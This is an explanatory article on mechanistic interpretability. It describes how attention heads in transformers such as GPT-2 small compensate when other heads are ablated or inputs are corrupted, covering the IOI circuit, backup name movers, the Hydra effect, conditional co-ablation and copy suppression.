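# How attention heads share and shift work when a transformer's input is perturbed

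## Attention heads, circuits and three kinds of perturbation

An attention head is a small unit that moves information between positions in a text. It is part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what such a network does in terms of its parts, often by breaking or swapping a part and watching the output. The results are harder to interpret when the rest of the network responds to the damage. Researchers have removed heads that plainly did a job and found that the network still did it. Others have garbled a prompt and still got the right answer. A few measurements and one well-studied circuit provide the evidence on whether other heads take over in such cases and whether the work moves from one layer to another.

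### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding table turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by an MLP, a feed-forward block that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, the 124-million-parameter OpenAI model used in much of this research, has vectors with 768 entries and twelve layers of twelve heads each. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the last position's vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities.

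*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a running vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds its output to. At any depth, this vector is the sum of the original embedding and all outputs so far. Whatever a head writes there persists unless a later component writes its negative.

A head does two separable things. It settles how much each position attends to each earlier one, and it carries something across. If $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, and $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, the head adds to position $i$ the vector

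$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j .$$

The learned matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ are fixed and determine what the head copies. The attention weights change with the text, because the head computes them by comparing a "query" vector at position $i$ with a "key" vector at each position $j$. One head can therefore change where a second head attends by altering the second head's query, without changing what the second head copies from any given position.

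Most textbook descriptions hide the fact that head outputs add up. They stack the results $r^1, \dots, r^{12}$ of a layer's heads into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. But cut that matrix into twelve blocks, one per head, and the product becomes

$$\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 & \cdots & W_O^{12} \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ \vdots \\ r^{12} \end{bmatrix} = \sum_k W_O^k r^k ,$$

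which is a plain sum with one term per head. So it makes sense to ask what a single head contributed.

Although the heads' outputs are added together, heads in different layers are not independent. The twelve heads of one layer run in parallel and cannot affect each other, but the heads of the next layer read a stream that includes their outputs. Removing one head may therefore change what later heads write.

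### Logit difference and direct contribution

The standard test case comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. The task's name is indirect object identification, or IOI. The measure of success is the logit difference

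$$m = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}} ,$$

where $z$ is a token's logit. Because of the way softmax works, $m$ is also the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. It ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

Each logit is the product of the final residual stream $x$ with one column of the unembedding matrix. The difference is therefore a projection of $x$ onto a single direction, a step that Florencio and Barton (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, write out in full:

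$$m = x \cdot d, \qquad d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} .$$

Since $x$ is a sum of outputs $o_c$, one per component, $m$ is also a sum, and its term $a_c = o_c \cdot d$ is component $c$'s direct contribution.

In an invented example, the stream has only two entries, with $u_{\text{Mary}} = (2, 0)$ and $u_{\text{John}} = (0, 1)$, so $d = u_{\text{Mary}} - u_{\text{John}} = (2, -1)$. Three heads write to the stream, and the embedding adds nothing. Head A writes $(1, 0)$ and contributes $+2$ to the difference between Mary's score and John's. Head B writes $(0.5, 1)$, which raises both scores by 1, so it contributes 0. Head C writes $(0, 1)$ and contributes $-1$. The stream ends at $(1.5, 2)$, which gives Mary a score of 3 and John a score of 2. The difference of 1 is the sum of the three heads' contributions, $2 + 0 - 1$.

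If B and C carried on as before, deleting head A would lower the difference to $-1$, and the model would rank John higher. If the measured difference is $+0.5$ instead, the deletion has lowered it by only 0.5 logits rather than 2, so the rest of the network has compensated for the other 1.5. Researchers call this self-repair. B may have risen from 0 to $+1.5$, C may have switched from opposing the answer at $-1$ to supporting it at $+0.5$, or each may have supplied part of the change. The output is the same in all these cases, and only the heads' separate contributions distinguish them.

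Real models normalise the residual stream before the unembedding by dividing it by a measure of its size, and removing a component changes that size. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) handle this by holding the scale at its value from the undamaged run and recording the remainder as a separate term, so that the terms still add up to the total.

The measure can mislead in two ways. A head that works entirely through other heads can be indispensable even if its direct contribution is near zero. The logit difference can also rise because the wrong answer's logit fell, a real risk when an intervention simply disrupts the model. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise checking the two logits separately, although they trust the logit difference more than any other measure.

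### Ablation and activation patching

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative while the rest of the model runs as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. This is crude because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the component's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation instead uses the component's average output over a reference set of prompts, which removes whatever varies across the set and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of set matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. If they had used ordinary IOI prompts, in which one name always occurs twice, the ablation would have preserved the information that a name was repeated.

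Resample ablation replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt, called the donor. The effect depends on the donor. A donor with three unrelated names supplies no useful signal, while one with Mary and John in exchanged roles supplies a signal for the wrong answer. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts zero, mean and resample ablation on one scale, where $+1$ is the intact signal, 0 is no signal and $-1$ is the opposite signal. The positions of zero and mean ablation on this scale vary from prompt to prompt, so two studies that report removing the same head may have done rather different things to it.

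Resample ablation is one direction of a more general technique, activation patching, which copies an internal value from a run on one prompt into a run on another. For example, the correct answer might be Mary for the clean prompt and John for a corrupted prompt in which Mary does the giving. Copying a clean value into the corrupted run tests whether that value is sufficient to restore the answer Mary. Copying a corrupted value into the clean run tests whether the original value is necessary for the model to answer Mary.

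When two paths can each carry the answer alone, putting a clean value in either one restores the answer, so both pass the test for sufficiency. Both fail the test for necessity because corrupting only one leaves the other working and the answer intact.

Patching reveals only what differs between the two prompts. If only the names differ, it finds where the model represents names but misses the components that detect that a gift is being given. A clean value copied in from a late layer also already reflects the computation in every earlier layer, so it can restore the answer by itself without being the whole mechanism. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends combining patching with ablation, held-out prompts and control patches of unrelated states.

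### The IOI circuit on an intact run

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one behaviour. To find the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues used path patching, which passes a head's changed output along one chosen path while holding the other heads at their normal values. They started at the output and found the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads, and so on back to the first layer. Each head is labelled by its layer and then its number within that layer, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

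The circuit follows a simple recipe: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, output the other.

| Heads | Layers | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads (0.1, 0.10, 3.0) | 0–3 | the second "John" | attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat |
| Previous-token heads (2.2, 4.11) | 2–4 | the word after the first "John" | record there that "John" came just before |
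| Induction heads (5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9) | 5–6 | the second "John" | find that record and mark the repeat by another route |
| S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10) | 7–8 | the final word, "to" | fetch the mark and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers (9.6, 9.9, 10.0) | 9–10 | the final word | attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers (10.7, 11.10) | 10–11 | the final word | attend to names and lower their logits |

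The S in S-inhibition stands for the subject, John. These heads attend mostly to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and write into the queries of the name movers. They mainly pass on the name's position. Wang and colleagues replaced their outputs with outputs from altered prompts, in which the cue to the name, the cue to its position, or both pointed the wrong way. Reversing the name cue lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, and reversing the position cue lowered it to $-0.99$. Reversing both lowered it to $-3.16$, meaning the name movers copied John about as strongly as they had copied Mary.

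Name movers copy almost anything they attend to. Given a name as input, each of the three puts that name among its five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Negative name movers do the same with the sign flipped, so they lower the score of the name they attend to. It is unclear why a model would have heads that lower the score of its own answer. Wang and colleagues guess that these heads hedge, which limits the penalty in training when the model is confidently wrong.

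These six groups contain 18 of the circuit's 26 heads. The other eight are backup name movers, which contribute little on an intact run and more when the main name movers are removed. When every head outside the circuit is mean-ablated, the 26 heads keep 87% of the original logit difference. The MLPs are never ablated, so the circuit explains how information about names moves through the model but not what the MLPs do to it.

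Later tests support this account of the circuit's output end. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, repeated the test by resampling each head's output at the final position. Again, the three name movers did the most to support the answer, and the two negative name movers did the most to oppose it. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) searched for the smallest set of heads at the final position that suffices for the task by its criterion. It found that three of the four S-inhibition heads were enough, but no single head or pair was. The search covered only the final position, so it could not have found the heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John".

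The "early" heads, in layers 0 to 6, work in the middle of the sentence and detect that John occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads, in layers 7 and 8, pass this information to the "late" heads, in layers 9 to 11, which work at the last word and write the answer. Florencio and Barton copied clean residual streams into corrupted runs of GPT-2 small and likewise found that the decisive information moved from the second subject mention to the final word between layers 6 and 8. Direct contribution captures almost only the late heads, because the early ones act through other heads, so a shift "from early to late" in that measure may not be a shift in where the computation happens.

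The layer numbers do not carry over to other models. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) found the same sequence of roles in GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, with prominent movers in layers 15 to 19. The negative mover's role had also changed. The only active one attends only to the second mention of the subject and makes the model less likely to predict that name, which helps the right answer.

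### Three kinds of perturbation

"Perturbing" a transformer can mean three quite different experiments: training a new model on re-encoded tokens, feeding corrupted text to a fixed model, or deleting parts of a model.

For the re-encoding, Florencio and Barton shuffled GPT-2's token numbers once, at random, as a light form of privacy protection, then trained a model of GPT-2 small's design from scratch on text in the new numbering. Token numbers are arbitrary labels, and the new model learned its embedding table from the shuffled ones, so nothing in its input was damaged or missing. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, also shuffled the token numbers when they trained their small arithmetic models, and they count the resulting sequences as clean. A second training run also brings differences, even without renumbering. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, five GPT-2-small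 models that Stanford researchers had trained from different random seeds needed two or three heads to meet a strict threshold for the IOI task, while OpenAI's model needed four.

Corrupting the text changes the model's input but not its weights. A corruption is label-preserving if the correct answer stays the same, as when misspelling "store" leaves the answer as Mary. This does not guarantee that the damaged text still determines the answer. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them with function words, scrambled letters or inserted irrelevant sentences, but left the answer options and the answer itself intact. They use "restoration" to mean that the model still performs the intended computation. At the highest corruption level, they corrupted all the unprotected text, so a correct answer may partly depend on facts the model learned in training, as they acknowledge for the pretrained models.

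Other edits change the answer. If Mary gives the drink, the right continuation is John, and a model that outputs John has not repaired anything, because its name movers are working normally on a different sentence. Most corrupted prompts in activation patching either change the answer in this way or, like the sentences with three unrelated names, have no single right answer.

A label-preserving edit can still disrupt the cue a circuit depends on. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the mention of John's gift, so that both names occurred twice. The correct answer was still Mary, but the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model scored John above Mary in 23% of cases. Adding a sentence about John did not reduce performance, so the added length was not the cause.

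Deletion leaves the prompt intact and removes part of the computation. This kind of perturbation also includes milder damage. Gupta and colleagues took ten heads that fetch the answer name in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and rounded their weights to 4-bit precision using a deliberately poor calibration. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the output fell by only 0.54.

A rise in another head's contribution means something different in each experiment. When a name mover is removed, "Mary" is still in the prompt and the early heads have still marked John as the repeated name, so a later head receives all the information needed to replace the name mover. After a misspelling, every layer may receive altered input, and a head that contributes more may simply be responding to different text. In a retrained model, a head's contribution has no earlier value to compare with,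 because head 9.9 in one model doesn't particularly correspond to head 9.9 in another.

There are four competing explanations for why a model's behaviour survives perturbation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) develop the explanation that dormant spare heads become active when the main heads are lost. Ahmad and colleagues hold that components which already opposed the signal, as in copy suppression, oppose it less once it weakens, and that nothing new switches on. Garg and Beck locate the recovery from corrupted text in the residual stream, where the effects of repair build up over many layers without depending on any particular head. The fourth possibility is that the same circuit keeps working because the changed prompt still gives its heads enough information. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests the limits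 of this explanation with prompts that repeat the name Mary two or three times.

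## The view that spare heads take over when others fail

The oldest of these explanations is that a transformer contains spare heads, which contribute little until the main heads are removed and then take over their job. If so, removing a main head should increase the contribution of particular other heads. Also preventing those heads from responding should then cause damage that the removal alone did not.

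### From removable heads to backup heads

The idea came from attempts to make models smaller. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) zeroed heads one at a time in two trained models, an English-to-French translator and a version of the language model BERT tuned to classify how two sentences relate. The translator's encoder, the half that processes the source sentence, has 96 heads. Only eight of them made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those cases the translations improved. Most layers in either model worked about as well with one head as with all of them. The clearest exception was the translator's last layer of attention from the decoder to the source sentence. Keeping only the best head there lowered BLEU, the usual score for translation quality, by more than 13 points from 36.

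Michel and colleagues then removed heads from across the whole network, starting with those that a gradient-based score ranked as least important. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but quality fell sharply after that. The remaining heads may have covered for the removed ones until too few were left, or the first heads removed may have done nothing useful while the later ones did. They measured only the output, so their results fit either explanation.

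After finding the three name movers of the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all three at once to check whether they had missed other heads that do the same job. The logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated their path patching with the name movers ablated and found other heads writing the answer. They named these heads "backup name movers" and kept the eight that had an effect above 2% and did not already belong to another group, a cut-off they call arbitrary.

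Only four of the eight heads look like spare name movers. These four (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) attend to Mary and copy her name, much as the name movers do. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to Mary and John and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and mainly raises John's score, while 9.7 attends to the second "John" and writes negatively. The removal also changed the negative name movers, which lowered the answer's score less than before. One of them, 10.7, began to raise it.

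Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was the cause. Dropout disables random parts of a network at each training step, so training favors models that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found compensation in a much larger model and on a different task. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one that asks which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured two effects on the logit of the token that the intact model ranked first. The direct effect is the layer's direct contribution to that logit. The total effect is how much the logit changes after a resample ablation of the layer, with the rest of the network free to respond.

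For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since a missing layer should also harm the later layers that use its output.

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time and measured the direct effects of all later layers again. In one example, when they removed attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more and the other attention layers hardly changed. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Many late MLP layers also changed. They normally lower the score of the model's top-ranked token, but they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised that score was removed.

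A two-line model separates these responses. Let $u$ be what a layer contributes on an intact run, $x$ what it contributes on the current run, and $f$ what a later layer adds, so that the output is $y = x + f$. Two choices of $f$ make $y$ indifferent to the removal of $x$:

$$f = -x \quad \text{(erasure)}, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \quad \text{(self-repair)}.$$

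Under erasure, the later layer cancels whatever the earlier one writes, so the output is always 0. Under self-repair, the later layer supplies whatever is missing, so the output is always $u$. In both cases, an experimenter who removes the earlier layer and measures only the output sees no change.

Across all 1,209 prompts, the compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit. When layer 23 of 32 was removed, its direct effect predicted 92% of the variance in the compensation. This is poor evidence for spare heads, because almost all of the response came from MLP layers that erased less. Attention played a larger part when the removed layer was earlier. McGrath and colleagues also removed whole attention layers, so their results do not show which heads responded.

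*The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations* (2023) found self-repair in a Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general cause. The paper conjectures instead that training itself sometimes breaks a component, which would favor networks that tolerate the loss. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) reports that the Hydra effect also emerges in toy models, so a large model is not necessary either.

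### Single heads on ordinary text

Both of these studies used a narrow set of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads while models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families read ordinary text, up to a million tokens of it. They tracked the logit of the correct next token and defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

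Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the measured change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is the change in the head's own direct effect. In the earlier example, the head contributes 2 logits but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.5, so self-repair is $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$. If nothing downstream responds, the two changes are equal and self-repair is zero. If the head supported the right token, a negative value means that removing it caused downstream changes that lowered the logit further.

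Most heads matter on few tokens, so Rushing and Nanda averaged over the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Many heads in later layers showed repair, across model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied widely between tokens. When the same head in Pythia-410M was removed, there was almost no repair on some tokens, while on others the repair exceeded what the head had contributed, so the model did better without it. One head in layer 20 had a substantial direct effect that had no clear relation to the loss from removing it.

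A dedicated spare for each main head would be unlikely to produce such erratic results. Rushing and Nanda doubt that a single mechanism explains them, and they identify two mechanisms that don't involve spare heads.

One is normalisation, the division of the final residual stream by a factor $S$ proportional to its size. A head that supports the right token tends to agree with the other components, so removing it usually shrinks the stream, and the new factor $S'$ is smaller than $S$. Everything left in the stream then counts for more. For a head whose removal affects nothing else,

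$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}} .$$

Even a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.2 logits to the lead of a token that is 10 logits ahead of another. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They had to limit each token's value to between 0 and 100% to get a stable figure, and they treat the result as a rough guide.

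The other is a small number of MLP neurons that had been lowering the right token's score and lowered it less after the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one late head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which neurons respond depends on the prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of the tokens.

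Two of Rushing and Nanda's observations do support a version of the spare-head view. On general text, the backup name movers of GPT-2 small sometimes move names even when no head is missing. They also began to move names on IOI prompts when Rushing and Nanda fed them the residual stream that the main name movers normally read. The backups are therefore ordinary name-moving heads that sit later in the network. Rushing and Nanda suggest that an earlier component writes a signal into the stream that a name needs moving, and that the first head able to move it does so and writes a signal that the task is complete. If that head is missing, the stream still carries the first signal when it reaches the next capable head.

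They call this the iterative inference hypothesis, because each layer improves a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. On this view, repair is a by-product of how the model normally works, which is more plausible than training building a reserve for damage that never occurs in use. However, the hypothesis does not fit every head, since Rushing and Nanda noticed informally that previous-token and induction heads do not seem to be repaired.

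### A toy example with two heads

It is no accident that researchers found backups only after breaking something. Suppose head A normally writes the answer "Mary", head B writes it only if A has not, and head C has nothing to do with the task. Let $a$ and $b$ equal 1 when the corresponding head is present and 0 when it is gone. The logit difference between Mary and John is

$$m = 2\,[\,a + (1-a)\,b\,].$$

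| Heads removed | Logit difference | Drop from the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 2 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 2 |
| A and C | 2 | 0 |

All three heads look useless when tested one at a time. Removing A and B together causes a drop of 2, although their separate effects add up to 0. The conditional effect of B, meaning the further drop from removing B once A is gone, is $2 - 0 = 2$. The conditional effect of C is $2 - 2 = 0$.

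Measuring direct contribution would identify A, which writes $+2$ on the intact run, but would still miss B, which writes nothing. Gradients also miss B, because the derivative of $m$ with respect to $b$ is $2(1-a)$, which is zero when A is present.

Gong and colleagues turn this example into a proof. They construct a model in which a dormant backup and an irrelevant head have the same activation, gradient and effect when removed alone. Any score computed from those three quantities must rate the two heads equally. But once the main path is removed, only removing the backup changes the output. The proof assumes a completely silent backup, whereas real ones usually contribute something. It also covers only information about one head at a time, so it doesn't rule out finding the backup by comparing heads on an intact run.

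### Conditional co-ablation

The method that Gong and colleagues propose, conditional co-ablation, measures how much more a head matters after the main heads are gone. The researcher first supplies the set $\mathcal{S}$ of main heads. Let $z_0$ be the intact model's logits for the whole vocabulary, and let a subscript list the heads removed. For each candidate head $u$, the method computes the effect of removing $u$ from the intact model and the effect of removing it from the model that already lacks $\mathcal{S}$:

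$$\delta z_u = z_0 - z_{\{u\}}, \qquad \delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}} = z_{\mathcal{S}} - z_{\mathcal{S}\cup\{u\}} .$$

The score is the growth in the size of the effect,

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{size}(\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}}) - \text{size}(\delta z_u), \qquad \text{size}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big],$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the intact model gives token $i$, $\bar v$ is the average of $v$ under those probabilities, and the outer expectation averages over prompts. So the size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes, weighted towards the tokens the model considered likely. A shift that raises all logits equally counts for nothing, which is right, because softmax ignores it.

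If the toy model's vocabulary contains only the two names, with intact logits of 2 for Mary and 0 for the other name, Mary has a probability of 0.88. Removing B after A lowers Mary's logit by 2, so B's score is the variance, $0.88 \times 0.12 \times 2^2 = 0.42$, and C's score is 0.

Subtracting the intact effect matters because a head that is important in both states is not a backup. Because the comparison removes the whole set at once, it also captures backups that respond only when two or three main heads are missing together. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect, $\delta z_{u|\mathcal{S}} - \delta z_u$, equals the sum of all its interactions with members of $\mathcal{S}$, in pairs, triples and larger groups.

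### What happens when GPT-2 small loses its name movers

In their main experiment, Gong and colleagues zeroed the three name movers in GPT-2 small on IOI prompts built from a single sentence pattern. The average logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, but the direct contributions changed far more.

| | Intact | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
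| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

The eight backups roughly tripled their contribution, as the spare-head view predicts. But the combined contribution of the other 133 heads changed just as much, from opposing the answer to supporting it, so the backups account for only about half of the heads' compensation. It is also disputed whether the responding heads are backups at all, since Ahmad and colleagues classify those they could test in this circuit as counterweights.

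Joint removals show a weaker form of the pattern in the toy example. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.28 logits and removing the eight backups lowered it by 0.30, but removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30. The eleven heads' separate effects add up to only 0.67. Removing the backups therefore lowered the difference by 0.30 while the name movers were present and by 1.02 once they were gone. With all eleven removed, the model still kept about half of its original logit difference and answered correctly on 71% of the prompts, so it had more to fall back on than the known backups.

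Gong and colleagues next ranked the 141 remaining heads by score and checked where the eight backups placed. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head. A random ranking would have an average AUC of 0.5.

| Ranking method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removing each head from the intact model | 0.603 |
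| Best gradient-based score on the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect of removing each head after the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth between the two states (conditional co-ablation) | 0.941 |

Most of the gain comes from comparing the model before and after the removal. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by the change in the best gradient-based score, the AUC reached 0.938. Despite this high AUC, only four of the eight highest-ranked heads were known backups, and only six of the top twenty were.

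This test favours the method somewhat, because Wang and colleagues had identified the eight backups by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact model alone, using heads that attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of its five heads were among the original eight. Conditional co-ablation identified these five heads with an AUC of 0.983, while removing heads one at a time did worse than chance.

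The intact model still gives more evidence about which heads are backups than the proof might suggest. Heads whose output rises and falls with that of the name movers tend to be backups, and ranking heads this way reached 0.93. Ranking them by how strongly they attend to "Mary" from the final word reached 0.96. That second measure requires knowing in advance what a name mover looks like, but it doesn't require removing any part of the model.

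The late heads' response depends on which heads are missing, and this is among the strongest points in favour of the view. To test whether any comparable damage would produce the same response, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, in damage to the task and in overall effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead, the AUC averaged about 0.40. Normalisation does not explain the response either, because the AUC rose to 0.983 when they held the scaling factors at their intact values.

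The backup heads also respond gradually, rather than switching on only when the main heads fail. As Gong and colleagues turned the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose by about 4, 8, 11 and 15%.

The freezing test by Gong and colleagues shows that the backups' response helps maintain the model's answer, which a rise in their contribution alone would not prove. They removed the name movers and held the backups at their outputs from the intact run, so that the backups could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Freezing the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest lowered it by 0.90, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with a wide spread.

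But the backups do not keep the logit difference up alone. With them frozen, it was still about 1.7, whereas it would have been close to zero if nothing had compensated for the name movers' lost 2.52 logits. Freezing eight heads chosen by a gradient-based score on the intact model, none of them a known backup, lowered the logit difference by 1.36. Gong and colleagues caution that these losses are not shares of the total repair, since other heads can still respond when some are frozen. Even so, a good part of the repair evidently runs through heads that nobody had labelled as backups.

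### Other tasks and models

There is less evidence outside this one circuit, partly because no other circuit has a documented list of backup heads. Gong and colleagues removed four groups of heads from the IOI circuit in turn, using three prompt forms for each, and measured repair by freezing every other head individually. Their score correlated positively with this measure in 11 of the 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12. It was about 0.2 for name movers and induction heads, 0.07 for S-inhibition heads and 0.03 for duplicate-token heads. The positive correlation in nearly every test suggests that the relationship is real, but it is too weak to help much in finding the heads responsible for the repair.

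They also tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, from Pythia-160M to Llama-3.1-8B. In each, they removed four induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, along with the ten heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest. In all eight models, this did more damage than removing the induction heads along with ten random heads. Random heads are a weak comparison, though, and in three of the models, choosing the ten heads with the largest effects when removed individually did even more damage. The best gradient-based score computed on the intact model also did slightly better on average than conditional co-ablation, so the method's large advantage in GPT-2 small did not extend to these models.

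Induction heads are a mixed case in other work too. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compares removing a model's five strongest induction heads with removing the whole community of heads around them. Compensation was most extreme in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, which is evidence against the informal impression that nothing compensates for the loss of induction heads. In the four models where the five heads mattered on their own, the effect of removing them plus the effect of removing the rest of the community was well over the effect of removing the whole community. In the toy example, by contrast, the separate effects add up to less than the joint one. A sum larger than the joint effect suggests that the heads work in sequence, so removing either group disrupts the same computation.

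Redundancy can also exist without any takeover. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that read both images and text, in cases where the picture contradicts what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote the learned answer. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the model's answer, removing any one of them did not. Individual removals still narrowed the learned answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 logits across the models studied, so each head was already contributing, rather than starting to contribute only when another was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the proportion of such examples was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

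Compensation itself is well established, and Gupta and colleagues also find it in Pythia, OPT and Llama models. The narrower claim, that particular heads that normally have little effect become important when particular others are removed, is well supported for the name movers of GPT-2 small, but the evidence elsewhere is only suggestive.

All of this evidence comes from deleting, replacing or weakening parts of a model while it processed an undamaged prompt. Rushing and Nanda point out that such an intervention can put the model into an internal state that no input could produce. Damaged text can impair a backup as well as the head it would replace. In the toy example, a misspelling that garbles "Mary" could disable both A and B. A backup could preserve the answer only if the misspelling disabled the main head but left the backup's input intact, and none of these experiments tested whether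 that happens.

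## The view that compensation is standing opposition being released

A head can contribute more after other heads are removed without being a spare. Suppose a late head normally lowers the score of whatever answer the earlier heads favour, and by more when they favour it more strongly. Removing the earlier heads weakens this opposition, so the logit difference falls by less than those heads had contributed, even though no other head has taken over their work. On the spare-head account, one must explain why training would prepare a model for damage that never occurs in use. This view avoids that problem if the opposing head does something useful on every ordinary run.

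### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers of the IOI circuit, behaves in this way. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what it does on ordinary web text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers favour "love", a word that is already in the sentence. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. The head acts only when earlier components favour a token that already appears in the context. In a sample from the 5% of predictions on which the head mattered most, 80% fitted this pattern.

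The mechanism is visible in the head's weights. Because the earlier layers raise the score of "love", the residual stream at "and" points partly in the unembedding direction for "love". The head's query and key weights match that direction to the earlier position of "love". To test this, McDougall and colleagues used each token's unembedding vector as the query and compared it with the early representations of all tokens in the vocabulary. The best match was the token itself in 95.7% of cases. They also computed how the head's output changes token scores when it attends to a given token. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten whose scores fell most.

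They also measured how much of the head's behaviour copy suppression explains. They removed everything the head writes directly to the output except copy suppression, and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change from removing the head's whole direct effect. Copy suppression preserved 76.9% of that effect.

In the IOI task, the name movers favour "Mary", so head 10.7 attends to "Mary" and lowers her score. Without the name movers, the stream carries less of "Mary", and the head attends to her less and subtracts less. McDougall and colleagues estimated how much of the self-repair comes about in this way. If $x_c$ is the direct contribution of a later head $c$ before the name movers are removed and $y_c$ its contribution afterwards, that head's share of the repair is

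$$\frac{y_c - x_c}{\sum_i (y_i - x_i)} ,$$

where the sum runs over all the heads downstream of the removed ones. The two negative name movers, 10.7 and 11.10, together had a share of 39%.

Much of the rest came from backup heads, which McDougall and colleagues treat as a separate mechanism. When the name movers copy Mary's name, negative heads attend more to Mary and lower her score, while backup heads, which raise her score by attending to her, attend less. Removing the name movers therefore changes both kinds of head in ways that raise Mary's score.

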